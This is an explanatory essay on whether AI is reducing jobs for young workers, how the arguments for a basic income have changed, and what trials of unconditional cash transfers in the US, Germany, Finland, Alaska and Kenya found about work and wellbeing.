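*CIO Dive* reports an analysis by the economists William Rodgers and Alice Kassens of American employment between April 2023 and December 2025. The employment rate of people aged 18 to 24 fell by more than two percentage points, mostly because more of them were looking for work without finding it. Workers aged 25 to 64 had no comparable decline. The labour market was at its strongest in April 2023, so the fall would be smaller if measured from a weaker month.

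Estimates of missing jobs depend even more on the baseline. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a calculation by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in 2026 than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. The calculation assumes that the old trend would have continued without AI, but the researchers warn that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall. Counted directly, without assuming a trend, white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

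The data also differ in size and coverage. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the household survey has a much smaller sample than the ADP records, which makes it hard to study a narrow age group at each level of exposure. Fairlie and Wu's finding of no significant increase therefore does not rule out a moderate one. The ADP data are precise, but they overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations and include only firms that survived the whole period. National surveys show a smaller gap for young workers, but in the same direction.

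Exposure scores add further uncertainty. Some rate what AI could do in principle, while Anthropic's measure draws on what people use AI for, which Anthropic says is still a fraction of what is feasible. Exposed workers also differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2025), a think tank, found that they were better paid, better educated and less likely to be unemployed. In its data, unemployment had risen less for them than for the least exposed workers, the reverse of what Kaymak reports for the period up to late 2026. Better AI, wider use of it and differences in method may each explain part of the reversal.

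Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations can also exaggerate job losses. Suppose each group employs 100 young people, and five graduates who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group now has 95 and the other has 105, a gap of almost 10 per cent, although everyone still has a job. So the 19 per cent gap in the ADP data does not mean that AI has left 19 per cent of these young people without work. Some have found other jobs, which may or may not be as good.

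Economists could instead compare firms that adopt AI with firms that do not. But a growing firm may adopt AI and hire people for the same reason, and a firm that does not use AI may lay people off because it has lost customers to a competitor that does. So even with millions of payroll records, researchers cannot tell which individuals would have had a job without AI. This supports Patel's doubt about compensating only the people whom AI displaces. Many of them would have no layoff to cite, because they were never hired in the first place.

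## How the argument for a basic income has changed

The best-known arguments for a basic income are older than the fear of AI, and none of them depends on a forecast about jobs. They would be equally strong or weak if everyone who wanted work could find it.

### Arguments that need no forecast

In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), Thomas Paine argued that the earth in its natural state belonged to everyone. People who farmed a piece of it owned the improvements they made but not the land itself, so they owed everyone else rent. Paine wanted the rent to fund a lump sum at the age of 21 and a yearly pension from 50. Rich and poor would both receive these payments, because he considered them a debt and not charity. His argument assumes that some wealth is common property and that money is a fair way to share it, but it does not depend on how many labourers landowners need.

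Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax as a simpler way to relieve poverty. The legal scholar Ava Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, traces the idea to the 1940s, when he worked at the US Treasury and wanted an alternative to central planning and paternalistic welfare. President Nixon later proposed a version for families with children, but it failed in the Senate. Friedman assumed that the state should keep people out of poverty, and that a single cash formula does this with less waste and interference than separate programmes. His case doesn't depend on the number of jobs, because people can be poor even in a booming economy.

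The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs thinks the purpose of a basic income is to make people free. In *Real Freedom for All* (1995), he argues that permission to do something is worth little to a person who lacks the means to do it. A cleaner who can't pay the rent without her job isn't free to refuse unpaid overtime. Van Parijs wants the highest basic income an economy can sustain, and would pay it even to people who would rather surf than work.

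Critics object that the surfer lives off other people's labour. Van Parijs answers that good jobs, like land, are scarce and valuable, so people who hold one have more than an equal share of a common resource and owe something to people without one. This argument becomes stronger if good jobs become scarcer, but it does not depend on AI.

### The premise that automation adds

The argument from automation has four steps:

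1. Machines will permanently reduce the demand for the labour of a large part of the workforce.
2. These people will not have enough income from property or existing benefits.
3. The automated economy will produce enough to support them.
4. An unconditional payment to everyone is a better way to support them than targeted benefits, guaranteed jobs or anything else.

A permanent payment makes sense as an answer to automation only if the demand for labour falls permanently. In an ordinary recession, temporary benefits support people who lose their jobs, and most of them find work again.

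In January 2016, Sam Altman, then president of Y Combinator, announced that it would fund a study of basic income. He expected technology to keep eliminating traditional jobs while creating enormous wealth, and thought that some kind of national basic income would follow. The study could show how people behave when they receive money, but it could not test his forecast, because everyone in it would still live in an economy full of jobs.

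The entrepreneur Andrew Yang made the argument in the 2020 Democratic presidential primary, and Semafor credits him with popularising the idea. Yang proposed $1,000 a month for every American adult. He said automation had already destroyed about four million manufacturing jobs and would soon reach truck drivers, shop workers and call-centre staff. Altman, by then running OpenAI, was making a similar case when it released GPT-4 in 2023. The Walrus pointed out that he had good reason to think about a solution, because his own company might cause the problem.

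Another version of the argument concerns the costs of digital goods. In Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen's *»We need to stop competing with machines and start complementing them«*, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger says that digital technology broke the link between growth and jobs about thirty years ago. Somebody has to build a car for each additional driver, but an online video can reach an additional viewer, and earn more advertising money, at almost no extra cost.

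Many supporters of a UBI avoided the automation argument. According to *UBI was already justified*, Yang used automation as a justification too early, which distracted people from the philosophical case. Relying on it also exposes supporters to a risk that Paine did not face. If they say a UBI is necessary because jobs are disappearing, and unemployment then stays at 4 per cent, their opponents can use that as a reason to reject the idea.

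By 2025 interest seemed to be fading. In *Basic Income Is Posthumanist*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2025) noted that her students at the Hertie School in Berlin no longer brought up basic income, once their favourite topic in her classes on AI and work. A colleague there thought the movement had lost momentum.

Since then, some of the cautious supporters have accepted a weaker form of the automation argument as a second reason to act. *UBI was already justified* warns that AI may be changing the labour market faster than welfare states can respond, though it rejects the idea that AI will instantly eliminate all work. Unemployment insurance does not help a designer who loses contracts without ever counting as unemployed, a junior lawyer who never gets a first job, or a teacher who keeps the job but has to produce twice as much for the same pay.

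This version of the argument is much easier to defend than one based on a permanent fall in the demand for labour, but it makes a weaker case for a basic income. If benefits arrive late or miss people, a government could try to fix the existing benefits instead.

### What company leaders and ministers proposed in 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has set out the most detailed conditions for a basic income. In May 2025 he suggested a "token tax" on AI companies, including his own, to offset job losses, according to the blog post *UBI* (2025). A token is the unit of text by which these companies measure and sell the use of their models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei calls lasting job loss "undesirable and dangerous" and wants governments to slow or prevent it first. He suggests wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid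 job, along with training grants and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs.

Amodei would go further only if job losses were large and permanently reduced the demand for labour. He thinks "a significant fraction of the labor force" would then need long-term income support, and names a UBI as one way to provide it. Support for only a fraction of the labour force would not strictly be a UBI, which goes to everyone.

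Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published alongside the essay, is more cautious still. It describes three scenarios. With unemployment of about 5 per cent, Anthropic proposes letting more people open tax-favoured investment accounts and letting those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. With 10 per cent, it proposes expanding unemployment insurance. Basic income appears only in the third scenario, "unprecedented" unemployment, where Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers. American unemployment was about 4 per cent in November 2026, so even the mildest scenario had not occurred.

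*Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) names Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk among those leaders. That is fair, but the three want different things. According to Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*, Altman told *The Atlantic* on 30 April 2026 that he no longer believed in a UBI as strongly as he once had. He still thought a fixed payment could be useful, but he expected AI to upset the balance between labour and capital, and said that people would need to share in the gains.

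Knight reports that Altman now prefers either "universal basic compute", which would give everyone a share of AI computing capacity, or a public wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund that can pay its returns to residents. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes such a fund among its proposals. The Decoder notes that the paper names OpenAI itself as a firm in which the gains from AI might concentrate.

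Altman's new argument, for shared ownership, depends only on a fall in labour's share of income, which can happen while everyone has a job. He thinks people will eventually invent new roles, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as "not a long-term jobs doomer".

Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, makes the boldest forecast, expecting AI and robotics to make work optional in less than 20 years, perhaps in 10 or 15. Knight quotes his prediction that nobody will be poor or need to save, because there will be a "universal high income". Rogelberg (2026) writes in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* that Musk has said little else about how this income would work.

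Ministers have mostly talked about helping people through a transition. Jason Stockwood, the British minister for investment, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the country needed to think about how to "soft-land those industries that go away". He suggested "some sort of UBI" with lifelong learning, so that people could retrain. Rogelberg adds that Stockwood had earlier suggested a tax on technology companies to pay for it. But retraining is only useful if there are other jobs to do, so Stockwood's proposal assumes that demand for labour will recover.

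The same is true of Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger. In March 2026 he said that an unconditional basic income could be part of the answer to AI. By October he had decided to stop using the term because he thought it was too loaded, but he still wanted to examine the concept. Unternehmen-Heute's *Wildberger will Grundeinkommens-Konzept weiter prüfen* reports that he expects more employment in the long run, in different jobs, though he would not guarantee that companies growing with AI will keep adding staff. He wants to tax the revenue from AI and spend the money on retraining and rebuilding the labour market.

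A journalist asked Chancellor Friedrich Merz about a basic income on 2 November, at the German government's Digital Summit. Merz said that he had always been reserved about the idea and saw many disadvantages, but that AI would change working life so fundamentally that Germans would have to think about such questions in the coming years. Walsroder Zeitung's *KI frisst Arbeitsplätze* took this as a hint of sympathy, because his party officially opposes a basic income. *AI, the Future of Work* (Mureithi, 2026), an article for the Basic Income Earth Network, goes a little further and says Merz acknowledged that the idea "deserves serious consideration". Merz's quoted remarks do not include any promise of funding.

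### Insurance, higher payments and ownership

Across these proposals, the reason for paying a basic income, the amount and the form of the payment have changed separately, and a person can accept one of the changes without the others.

Friedman wanted to help people because they were poor. Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who ran for Congress in 2026, instead wants to insure people against harm that AI might cause them. He told Semafor that his AI Dividend would pay Americans directly once the economy met certain conditions. Unlike ordinary insurance, it would pay people whether or not they had lost anything themselves, but only in bad times.

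Much then depends on the trigger. A rule based on unemployment would have paid nothing in November 2026, while one based on the labour share, then at a record low, might have been paying for some time. If people drift slowly into worse jobs, as Imas fears, unemployment might never rise enough to trigger payments. Anthropic advises governments to also watch wages, underemployment, labour force participation and the labour share, since people may keep their jobs while their pay and security get worse.

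The change from a basic to a high income is mostly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a government funds a UBI with a flat tax on all other income. Its budget balances when

payment = tax rate × average income

A 20 per cent tax on an average income of $60,000 would give everyone $12,000 a year. To pay everyone $60,000 at the same tax rate, the average income would have to be $300,000, which would take growth in income per person of about 8 per cent a year for 20 years, or about 17 per cent a year for ten. Without that growth, even a 100 per cent tax would only just cover the payment, and nobody would have a financial reason to work. The high income Musk describes therefore depends on extraordinary growth, unlike Yang's $1,000 a month.

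Growth is also the best reason to doubt that a fixed cash payment is enough. If average income rose from $60,000 to $300,000 and the UBI stayed at $12,000, the payment would fall from 20 per cent of average income to 4 per cent. Someone living on it could buy as much as before but would be far behind anyone who owned shares. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues for broader ownership because, as labour counts for less in production, wealth goes mostly to those who "own the robots".

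A government could also solve this problem without owning anything, by setting the UBI at a fixed percentage of average income. Ownership might give people a firmer claim, depending on who holds the shares. If a public fund owns them, a later government can still cut the dividend, but in investment accounts like the ones Anthropic wants to expand, people hold the shares in their own names.

Ownership does not guarantee a large payment either. Fortune (2026) quotes President Trump's prediction that the public "will become very rich" if it gets something back, and reports that in the same month Senator Bernie Sanders proposed paying people $1,000 a year from a government stake in AI companies. Altman's earlier American Equity Fund, which he wanted to finance by taxing land and the value of companies, would have paid a projected $13,500 a year after ten years. Liu calls that paltry for a plan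 that uses the language of ownership, since few people could live on it without working.

### What the evidence supports so far

Paine's claim about the earth and Van Parijs's claim about freedom are moral claims, so labour statistics cannot prove them. Friedman's case depends partly on facts, including the well-established fact that working-age adults without children receive little support in the United States.

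The fall in hiring of young people into exposed jobs also gives the weaker automation argument some support. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Rogelberg that one reason to consider unconditional payments is that young people may be especially vulnerable to automation and often have too short a work history to qualify for unemployment insurance.

No comparable evidence shows that the demand for labour is falling permanently. In Germany, where the chancellor has started to discuss the idea, the government-backed Institute for Employment Research found in October 2026 that AI had so far eliminated hardly any jobs (ntv, *IAB-Studie*, 2026). Experts told a parliamentary panel a few weeks earlier that AI was currently changing jobs more than destroying them (Bundestag, *Experten sehen in Künstlicher Intelligenz keinen „Jobkiller*, 2026). Andrea Nahles, head of the Federal Employment Agency, expects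 AI to eliminate 800,000 German jobs within 15 years and to create about as many (Rhein-Zeitung, *Nahles*, 2026). Those figures suggest that workers will need retraining more than a permanent income.

But today's employment figures can't rule out a permanent fall in employment later. In several of the models described earlier, wages keep rising until machines can do nearly everything, and only then stop growing or collapse. The forecast depends on what AI will be able to do, so low unemployment in 2026 is little reason for people who expect AI to match human workers at every task to change their minds.

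Ryan Bourne, an economic policy expert at the libertarian Cato Institute, gives a theoretical reason to reject the forecast. He told Semafor that comparative advantage doesn't disappear when AI improves, so people will move to other tasks as machines take over the old ones. This is a good argument that people will still be able to find paid work, but it doesn't show that the work will pay well. In Restrepo's model, people always have a comparative advantage in something, yet their wages can't rise above the cost of the computing that could replace them.

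The premise that an automated economy will be rich enough to support everyone at a high standard is also a forecast. The fall in labour's share of income gives some support to Altman's concern about capital, but the share was already well below its 1960 peak before AI could do office work, so AI cannot explain all of the fall.

### Paying early and paying everyone

Bourne's other objection is that a UBI would be a waste now. He estimates that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, half of today's federal budget. The money would address what he calls "a labor-market apocalypse we haven’t yet seen". The net cost would be much lower, but a government that collects and returns trillions of dollars to solve a future problem still needs a reason to start now.

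Supporters give a political reason for acting now. Bores thinks it will be much harder to recover money after a handful of companies have displaced many workers and captured the value. Marinescu worries that once the winners know who they are, they will ask why they should pay for other people's problems. At the moment nobody is quite sure whether they will win or lose, which makes it a better time to agree on terms.

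This is a persuasive case for deciding early, but a government can decide early without paying early. It could pass a law with a trigger, as Bores suggests, or buy shares in AI companies while it still has the influence to do so. A law is the weaker protection, since the winners Marinescu has in mind could lobby a later legislature to repeal it. Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen, a German group that campaigns for basic income, wants payments to start before a crisis. Mureithi agrees, because he thinks economic security should not depend on having a job. His reason is closer to Van Parijs's argument than to the insurance argument, and it would apply equally if AI did not exist.

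Targeted help would be cheaper than paying everyone. Two American nonprofits have tried it, paying $1,000 a month for a year to people who have lost work or pay to AI. According to *UBI was already justified*, they planned for 25 to 50 recipients and started with about $300,000, enough for 25. A national version would have to decide whether to include freelancers whose rates collapsed and graduates who never got an interview. Officials could spend years arguing over proof that AI was the cause, which even the payroll studies could not establish.

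But this reply works only against schemes whose payments depend on why someone lost income. Payments under a guaranteed income or a negative income tax depend only on how much income a person has, which tax offices already try to measure. Against these schemes, supporters of a UBI have to rely on its smaller advantages in stigma, timing and political support.

### Losing the power to bargain

Liu accepts that a UBI could reduce inequality but objects to the way technology executives use it. They describe automation as something that happens by itself, after which the state compensates the people it hurts, whereas Liu argues that executives choose what to automate. Supermarkets installed self-checkout machines to move work from paid staff to customers, and warehouse owners automate partly to control labour. If firms know that the state will support the workers they dismiss, they can automate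 more aggressively while keeping control of the technology, the data and most of the wealth. Liu would give workers more say over these choices through unions, employee ownership and industry-wide bargaining.

Funding the UBI with taxes on AI companies could weaken this effect. Marinescu expects such taxes to slow the adoption of AI, which would give displaced workers more time to find other jobs. Amodei also doesn't fit Liu's description very well, since he puts preventing job losses ahead of compensating for them. Neither point addresses Liu's complaint that workers have no say in the technology itself.

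Bryson worries about what happens to people whom nobody needs. When someone pays for a person's skill, she argues, that person gains security as well as money, because somebody now depends on them. People who live on a transfer lose this protection, and if a government decides it can no longer afford them, it "can just cut off the spigot". Bryson thinks that cutting people off from the economy makes them expendable to tyrants, and she would rather raise minimum wages and enforce decent working conditions.

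Van Parijs expects a basic income to give workers more bargaining power, while Bryson expects them to have less. Both can be right, because bargaining power depends on how well a worker can manage without the job and how much the employer would lose if the worker left. A UBI helps with the first. A cleaner who gets $1,000 a month from the state can refuse unpaid overtime, and her employer has to offer better terms as long as the building needs a person to clean it. If a robot can clean it for less, she can still refuse, but her employer loses nothing when she does.

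Bryson's alternative has the same weakness, because a minimum wage helps only people whose work employers still need. If a machine can do the work for $8 an hour, a minimum wage of $15 gives employers another reason to buy the machine. Liu's unions would also lose their main source of bargaining power if a strike no longer stopped production. Both proposals work best if the automation forecast is wrong, or if workers influence which machines companies build while they still have the power to do so.

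Once employers no longer needed most people's work, people would have to protect their income mainly by voting. Retired people show that this can work. Few employers need them, yet they receive far more public money than most groups, and politicians are afraid to cut it. But most of them paid into the system for decades, and nearly all working people expect to retire one day. The owners of an automated economy might not feel the same about people who had never worked and whom they never expected to need.

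## What trials of unconditional cash have found

The basic income study that Sam Altman announced in 2016 began payments in November 2020. For three years, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month with no conditions, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. A lottery decided who received which amount. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) describe the effects on recipients' work in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, and they revised their estimates in January 2026.

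The trial admitted only people with household incomes up to three times the federal poverty level. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and lived in northern Illinois or north central Texas, about half of them in or around Chicago, Dallas or Fort Worth. Their average household income was about $29,900 in the year before they enrolled, and 58 per cent of participants had a job.

The results are more trustworthy than most. The $50 kept the comparison group in touch, so 96 per cent of participants answered the last main survey, and the researchers could check many answers against the earnings that employers report to state unemployment insurance offices. Because the payment did not shrink when people earned more, and nobody's taxes rose to fund it, the trial measured almost only the income effect.

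### Less work and more leisure

The payments lowered the share of recipients with a job by 4.1 percentage points, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 point to about 7. In the comparison group, 63 per cent had a job. Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of data. The estimated fall was 2.3 points using surveys alone and 6.6 points using employers' reports alone, so Vivalt and colleagues combined them.

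Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week on average, but many did not change their hours, while a few stopped working or took longer to start. Most of the fall came from people leaving their main job, and few gave up a second job. This may be because low-paid jobs often have fixed hours. At the start of the trial, 44 per cent of participants with jobs said they wanted to work more or fewer hours than they did.

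The gap in employment widened during the study and then narrowed near the end, when recipients began to look harder for work. After the payments stopped, the remaining difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

Participants recorded their activities in diaries on a phone app. With the extra time, they increased their leisure the most, and the researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job hunting and self-improvement.

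Vivalt and colleagues combined 35 measures of job quality, including pay, benefits, stability and treatment at work, and found no improvement among people who received cash payments. Recipients' hourly pay was 13 cents lower on average, and the data rule out a rise of more than 58 cents. Supporters of cash payments often argue that people will use the security to find better jobs. Recipients did take more time between jobs, adding 0.8 months to an average spell of 7.8 months, but they applied for fewer positions.

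The payments had no significant effect on education overall. The estimated effect was larger for people in their twenties, who also cut back most on work, so some of them may have been studying. Recipients became more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a business, but not significantly more of them started one.

In the first year, recipients reported higher life satisfaction and better moods than the comparison group. By the second year the difference was no longer significant, and by the end of the trial it was slightly negative, though still within the range of chance.

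Miller, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *Does Income Affect Health?*, found that unconditional cash led to large but short-lived improvements in stress and access to food. Recipients used more hospital and dental care, but their physical health did not improve, and neither did their mental health after the first year. The health of children in their households did not change.

*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports that parents who received the cash spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. These parents also reported more developmental difficulties in their children, possibly because they were watching them more carefully. Parents' stress fell only in the first year, and Krause and colleagues found no effect on whether people had more children. *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes,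 Broockman and colleagues, 2026) reports that couples mostly kept the same division of labour at home.

Over three years, the payments did little to improve recipients' jobs, education or health, but they were better at giving poor people more choice. Recipients could have kept working and spent all the money on goods, but some used it to take more free time. Vivalt and colleagues think policymakers should take that choice seriously as evidence of what people want.

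### How much of the money the household kept

A household that works less gains less than the full payment. The comparison group received $50 a month, so the trial measured the effect of an extra $950 a month, or $11,400 a year.

| | Per year | Per month | Per extra dollar paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cash | $11,400 | $950 | $1.00 |
| Fall in the recipient's own income | $1,800 | $150 | 16 cents |
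| Fall in the whole household's income, including the recipient's | $3,200 | $267 | 28 cents |
| What the household gained | $8,200 | $683 | 72 cents |

These figures are before tax. The difference between 16 and 28 cents arises because other people in the household also worked less. Recipients' partners, who were not sent payments, cut their hours by about as much as the recipients did.

The household figure is less certain than the personal one. When asked for a single total, households reported that their income fell by $4,300 a year, or 38 cents per dollar received. But when recipients gave a single total for their own income, they reported a larger fall ($2,400) than Vivalt and colleagues found by adding up each source of income and checking wages against employers' reports. Vivalt and colleagues therefore reduced the household figure in the same proportion. Even without that adjustment,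 households kept 62 cents of each dollar.

Governments also lost about 4 cents in tax for each dollar paid, mostly in payroll taxes. If the same happened in a public programme, each dollar of payments would cost the treasury about $1.04.

Recipients appear to have spent nearly all they gained. Their measured spending rose by $284 a month, which the researchers think is an underestimate because people forget purchases when surveyed. Their net worth barely changed, so they had little saved when the payments ended.

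### Germany: the same cut in hours, but lasting gains in wellbeing

A German trial that began in June 2021 paid €1,200 a month, tax-free, for three years. The campaign group Mein Grundeinkommen financed it from private donations, and academic researchers designed it. More than two million people applied. The researchers chose participants who were 21 to 40 years old, lived alone and had a net income of €1,100 to €2,600 a month. They paid 107 participants and compared them with the other 1,580, who received only small fees for answering surveys.

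*Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found no effect on employment in the German trial. In social security records, employment fell by 0.3 percentage points more among recipients than in the comparison group. But the trial had so few recipients that the margin of error is about 5 points in either direction. That range includes the 4.1-point fall in the American trial, so the result doesn't show that Germans responded differently from Americans.

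German recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, the same reduction as in the American trial, although the German figure could be due to chance. Some seem to have moved from full-time to part-time work. A similar cut in hours costs the state more in Germany than in the United States because Germany taxes earnings more heavily. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that public revenue fell by about €90 a month per recipient, or 7.5 per cent of the payment. This estimate is also imprecise, and the data are compatible with both a loss of almost 19 per cent and a small gain.

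The trials differ much more on wellbeing. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, found that the payments improved mental health by 0.31 standard deviations, purpose in life by 0.25 and life satisfaction by 0.43. A gain of 0.25 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to above about 60 per cent of it. The gains did not fade during the three years. Eighteen months after the last payment, a combined index of mental health and wellbeing was still 0.36 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.38 during the programme.

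The finding on purpose bears directly on whether people need a job to feel that their lives have meaning, but it is weaker than the other two. It comes from one survey question. Recipients started with a slightly lower sense of purpose than the comparison group, and the estimate of 0.25 is the difference between the two groups' changes. The difference between their levels is only weakly significant. About half of the estimate comes from a decline in the comparison group. Still, the gap in purpose remained at roughly 0.3 standard deviations a year and a half after the payments ended.

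More importantly, 94 per cent of these people were working for pay at the start, and the payments caused no detectable fall in employment. The trial therefore suggests that money can add to working people's sense of purpose, but it provides almost no evidence about people who have the money and no work.

German recipients stayed happier, but American recipients did not. One possible reason, according to Bohmann and colleagues, is that the American payment went to households averaging three members, while each German had €1,200 to spend alone. The Germans also had health insurance and stronger protection at work, so they could use the money to change their lives instead of covering emergencies. They slept more, travelled more and spent over an hour more each week with friends. The researchers add that the Americans' withdrawal from work may have cancelled some of the benefit of the cash.

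Savings may be a simpler explanation, at least for the lasting effects. German recipients reported saving about €455 a month more than the comparison group, which comes to more than €16,000 over three years. Someone with that much saved is still better off than before when the payments stop, so the survey 18 months later may have measured the effect of having savings as well as any lasting change in how people lived. The American recipients had no comparable savings. Because the trials also differed in household size, income and public services, comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

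The German trial had enough recipients to detect a sizeable change in life satisfaction, but not to compare groups such as men who left school early and women with degrees. Because it admitted only people who lived alone, it provides little evidence about parents or about partners who cut their hours. All the wellbeing measures were self-reported, so recipients might have overstated their wellbeing to make the payments look good. Bohmann and colleagues doubt this, partly because recipients supported a universal basic income no more strongly than the comparison group did when the trial ended.

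### Why thirty American trials seem to disagree with the largest ones

Americans have run a remarkable number of these experiments. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, count 122 that started between 2017 and 2025 and paid out $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 assigned the payments at random and published results on employment. On average, these 30 trials raised employment by 0.8 percentage points. The four with at least 500 recipients lowered it by an average of 3.2 points:

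| Trial | Recipients | Total paid to each | Effect on employment, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG:LEAP, Los Angeles | 3,202 | $12,000 | −4 |
| Chelsea Eats, Massachusetts | 1,067 | $2,700 | +0.2 |
| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas | 1,000 | $36,000 | −4.1 |
| Compton Pledge, California | 695 | $12,000 | −5 |

The average of +0.8 gives the same weight to a trial with 100 recipients as to one with 3,202. Weighting each trial in Corinth and Mayhew's list by its number of recipients changes the average to −0.4.

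Small trials are also very noisy. Half of the 30 had 151 recipients or fewer, and the average trial lost touch with 37 per cent of its participants. Suppose a trial starts with 151 recipients and 175 people in the comparison group, loses 37 per cent of each, and about half of the people in both groups have jobs. Even if the cash has no effect, chance alone will often produce a difference in employment of 7 percentage points, and occasionally one of 14. The published results range from a fall of 18.9 points in Montgomery County, Maryland, to a rise of 20 points in Denver, and neither is a believable estimate of how cash affects employment.

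But chance should make about as many results too high as too low, so much of the error should cancel out across 26 small trials. Their average effect is +1.4 points, and chance could plausibly have shifted that average by about 3 points. The true effect could therefore be zero or a small fall, but a shift of that size is not quite enough to allow for −3.2.

Attrition could explain the rest, because the people who drop out can differ between the two groups. Suppose a trial has 100 people in each group and 50 in each have jobs, so the true effect is zero. Recipients feel grateful, and 80 of them answer the final survey, including 40 with jobs. In the comparison group, many people with jobs are too busy for a survey that brings them nothing, so only 25 of them answer, along with 35 people without jobs. Measured employment is then 50 per cent among recipients and 42 per cent in the comparison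 group, an apparent gain of 8 points.

Attrition could just as easily bias a result downwards, and Corinth and Mayhew do not claim to know the direction of the bias in each trial. BIG:LEAP was large but lost 55 per cent of its original sample, so size alone does not make a trial reliable. The OpenResearch trial deserves the most weight because it kept nearly all its participants and its researchers could check their answers. It is therefore better evidence for a moderate fall in employment than the average of the four trials.

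Results also depend on when recipients are surveyed. In *Basic Income and the Dynamics of Employment and Human Capital*, García, Warren and Watson (2025) report on a trial in a poor, non-urban area. Recipients' employment was 58 per cent lower than the comparison group's after six months, but the difference had gone after fifteen months. The researchers conclude that people took time off, dealt with health problems and went back to work.

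Corinth and Mayhew work at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for guaranteed income and funded some of the early pilots, reads the evidence the opposite way. Its *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) covers more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work rose substantially in nearly 60 per cent of the programmes with relevant findings, and argues that money helps people pay for the childcare and transport they need in order to work.

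Some of its most striking figures compare the same people before and after a pilot, with no comparison group. In Seattle, employment among participants rose from 37 to 66 per cent during the pilot. In Saint Paul, Minnesota, it rose from 49 to 63 per cent. But most of these pilots took place while the country was recovering from the pandemic, when many people would have found jobs anyway.

In the OpenResearch trial, the share of recipients who reported having a job rose from 58 per cent at the start to about 72 per cent during the trial. In the comparison group, it rose from 59 to 74 per cent, so recipients' employment rose by less than it would have without the payments. Without a comparison group, the recipients' 14-point rise would have looked like a gain from the cash.

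Reports can also disagree about trials that had a comparison group. The Economic Security Project reports that full-time work rose by 10 percentage points in the trial in Ithaca, New York, and was still higher among recipients than in the comparison group six months after the payments ended. Corinth and Mayhew list an employment effect of zero for the same trial. Both can be right if people moved from part-time to full-time jobs, since that leaves the number of people in work unchanged. But the trial had only 110 recipients, so a change of this size could easily be due to chance.

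The Economic Security Project also says that people who cut back on work often do so by dropping a second or third job to be with their children, and that single parents in Texas and Illinois were 18 per cent less likely to have two jobs. That may be true of single parents, but across all recipients in those states, most of the fall in work came from people leaving their main job. Recipients also did not report significantly fewer problems with childcare, transport or other barriers to work. Cash may still help particular groups, such as young people leaving foster care, to find jobs, but most of the trials are too small to confirm it.

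### Finland, Alaska, Kenya and the 1970s

The older and foreign evidence is useful mainly because the payments were designed differently. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month in place of their basic unemployment benefit. They kept the money if they found a job, so they gained more from working, but most had the same income as before if they stayed out of work. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes the trial as a test of removing a welfare trap, with little income effect.

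Employment among recipients of Finland's basic income did not change measurably in the first year, though it should have risen sharply if welfare traps were keeping many Finns out of work. In the second year, recipients worked about six days more than the comparison group, but the government had by then tightened the rules for other unemployed people, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to the basic income. Bernhard and colleagues summarise the later analysis as finding that the basic income had no effect on employment.

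In the American negative income tax experiments of the 1970s, which covered about 8,700 participants according to Corinth and Mayhew, payments shrank as people earned more. This added a substitution effect to the income effect. In a well-known comparison of the four experiments, the economist Philip Robins estimated that the payments reduced work by about two weeks of full-time employment a year for husbands and three weeks for wives and single mothers. These reductions are larger than a pure income effect would be, but they may be a better guide to the effects of a payment that comes with a tax on earnings.

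Alaska's dividend is permanent, unlike the payments in these experiments. Nearly every resident receives it, so Marinescu and the economist Damon Jones compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had resembled it before the dividend began. Bernhard and colleagues report that Marinescu and Jones found no effect on employment and a rise of 1.8 percentage points in part-time work.

Jones and Marinescu suggest that some Alaskans work less, but that everyone's spending creates enough jobs in shops and services to make up for it. A trial that pays a few hundred people scattered across a city couldn't detect that effect on jobs. Corinth and Mayhew cite other economists who used survey data on Alaskans and found that a 10 per cent rise in income reduced work by 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. The Alaskan evidence is mixed, and it can't show what would happen with a payment large enough to live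 on.

In a trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in 44 villages about 75 US cents a day for twelve years. Adults in another 80 villages received the same amount for two years, those in 71 villages received a lump sum, and those in 100 villages received nothing. After about two years, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found no overall reduction in work. People shifted from working for wages to working for themselves, often in small businesses.

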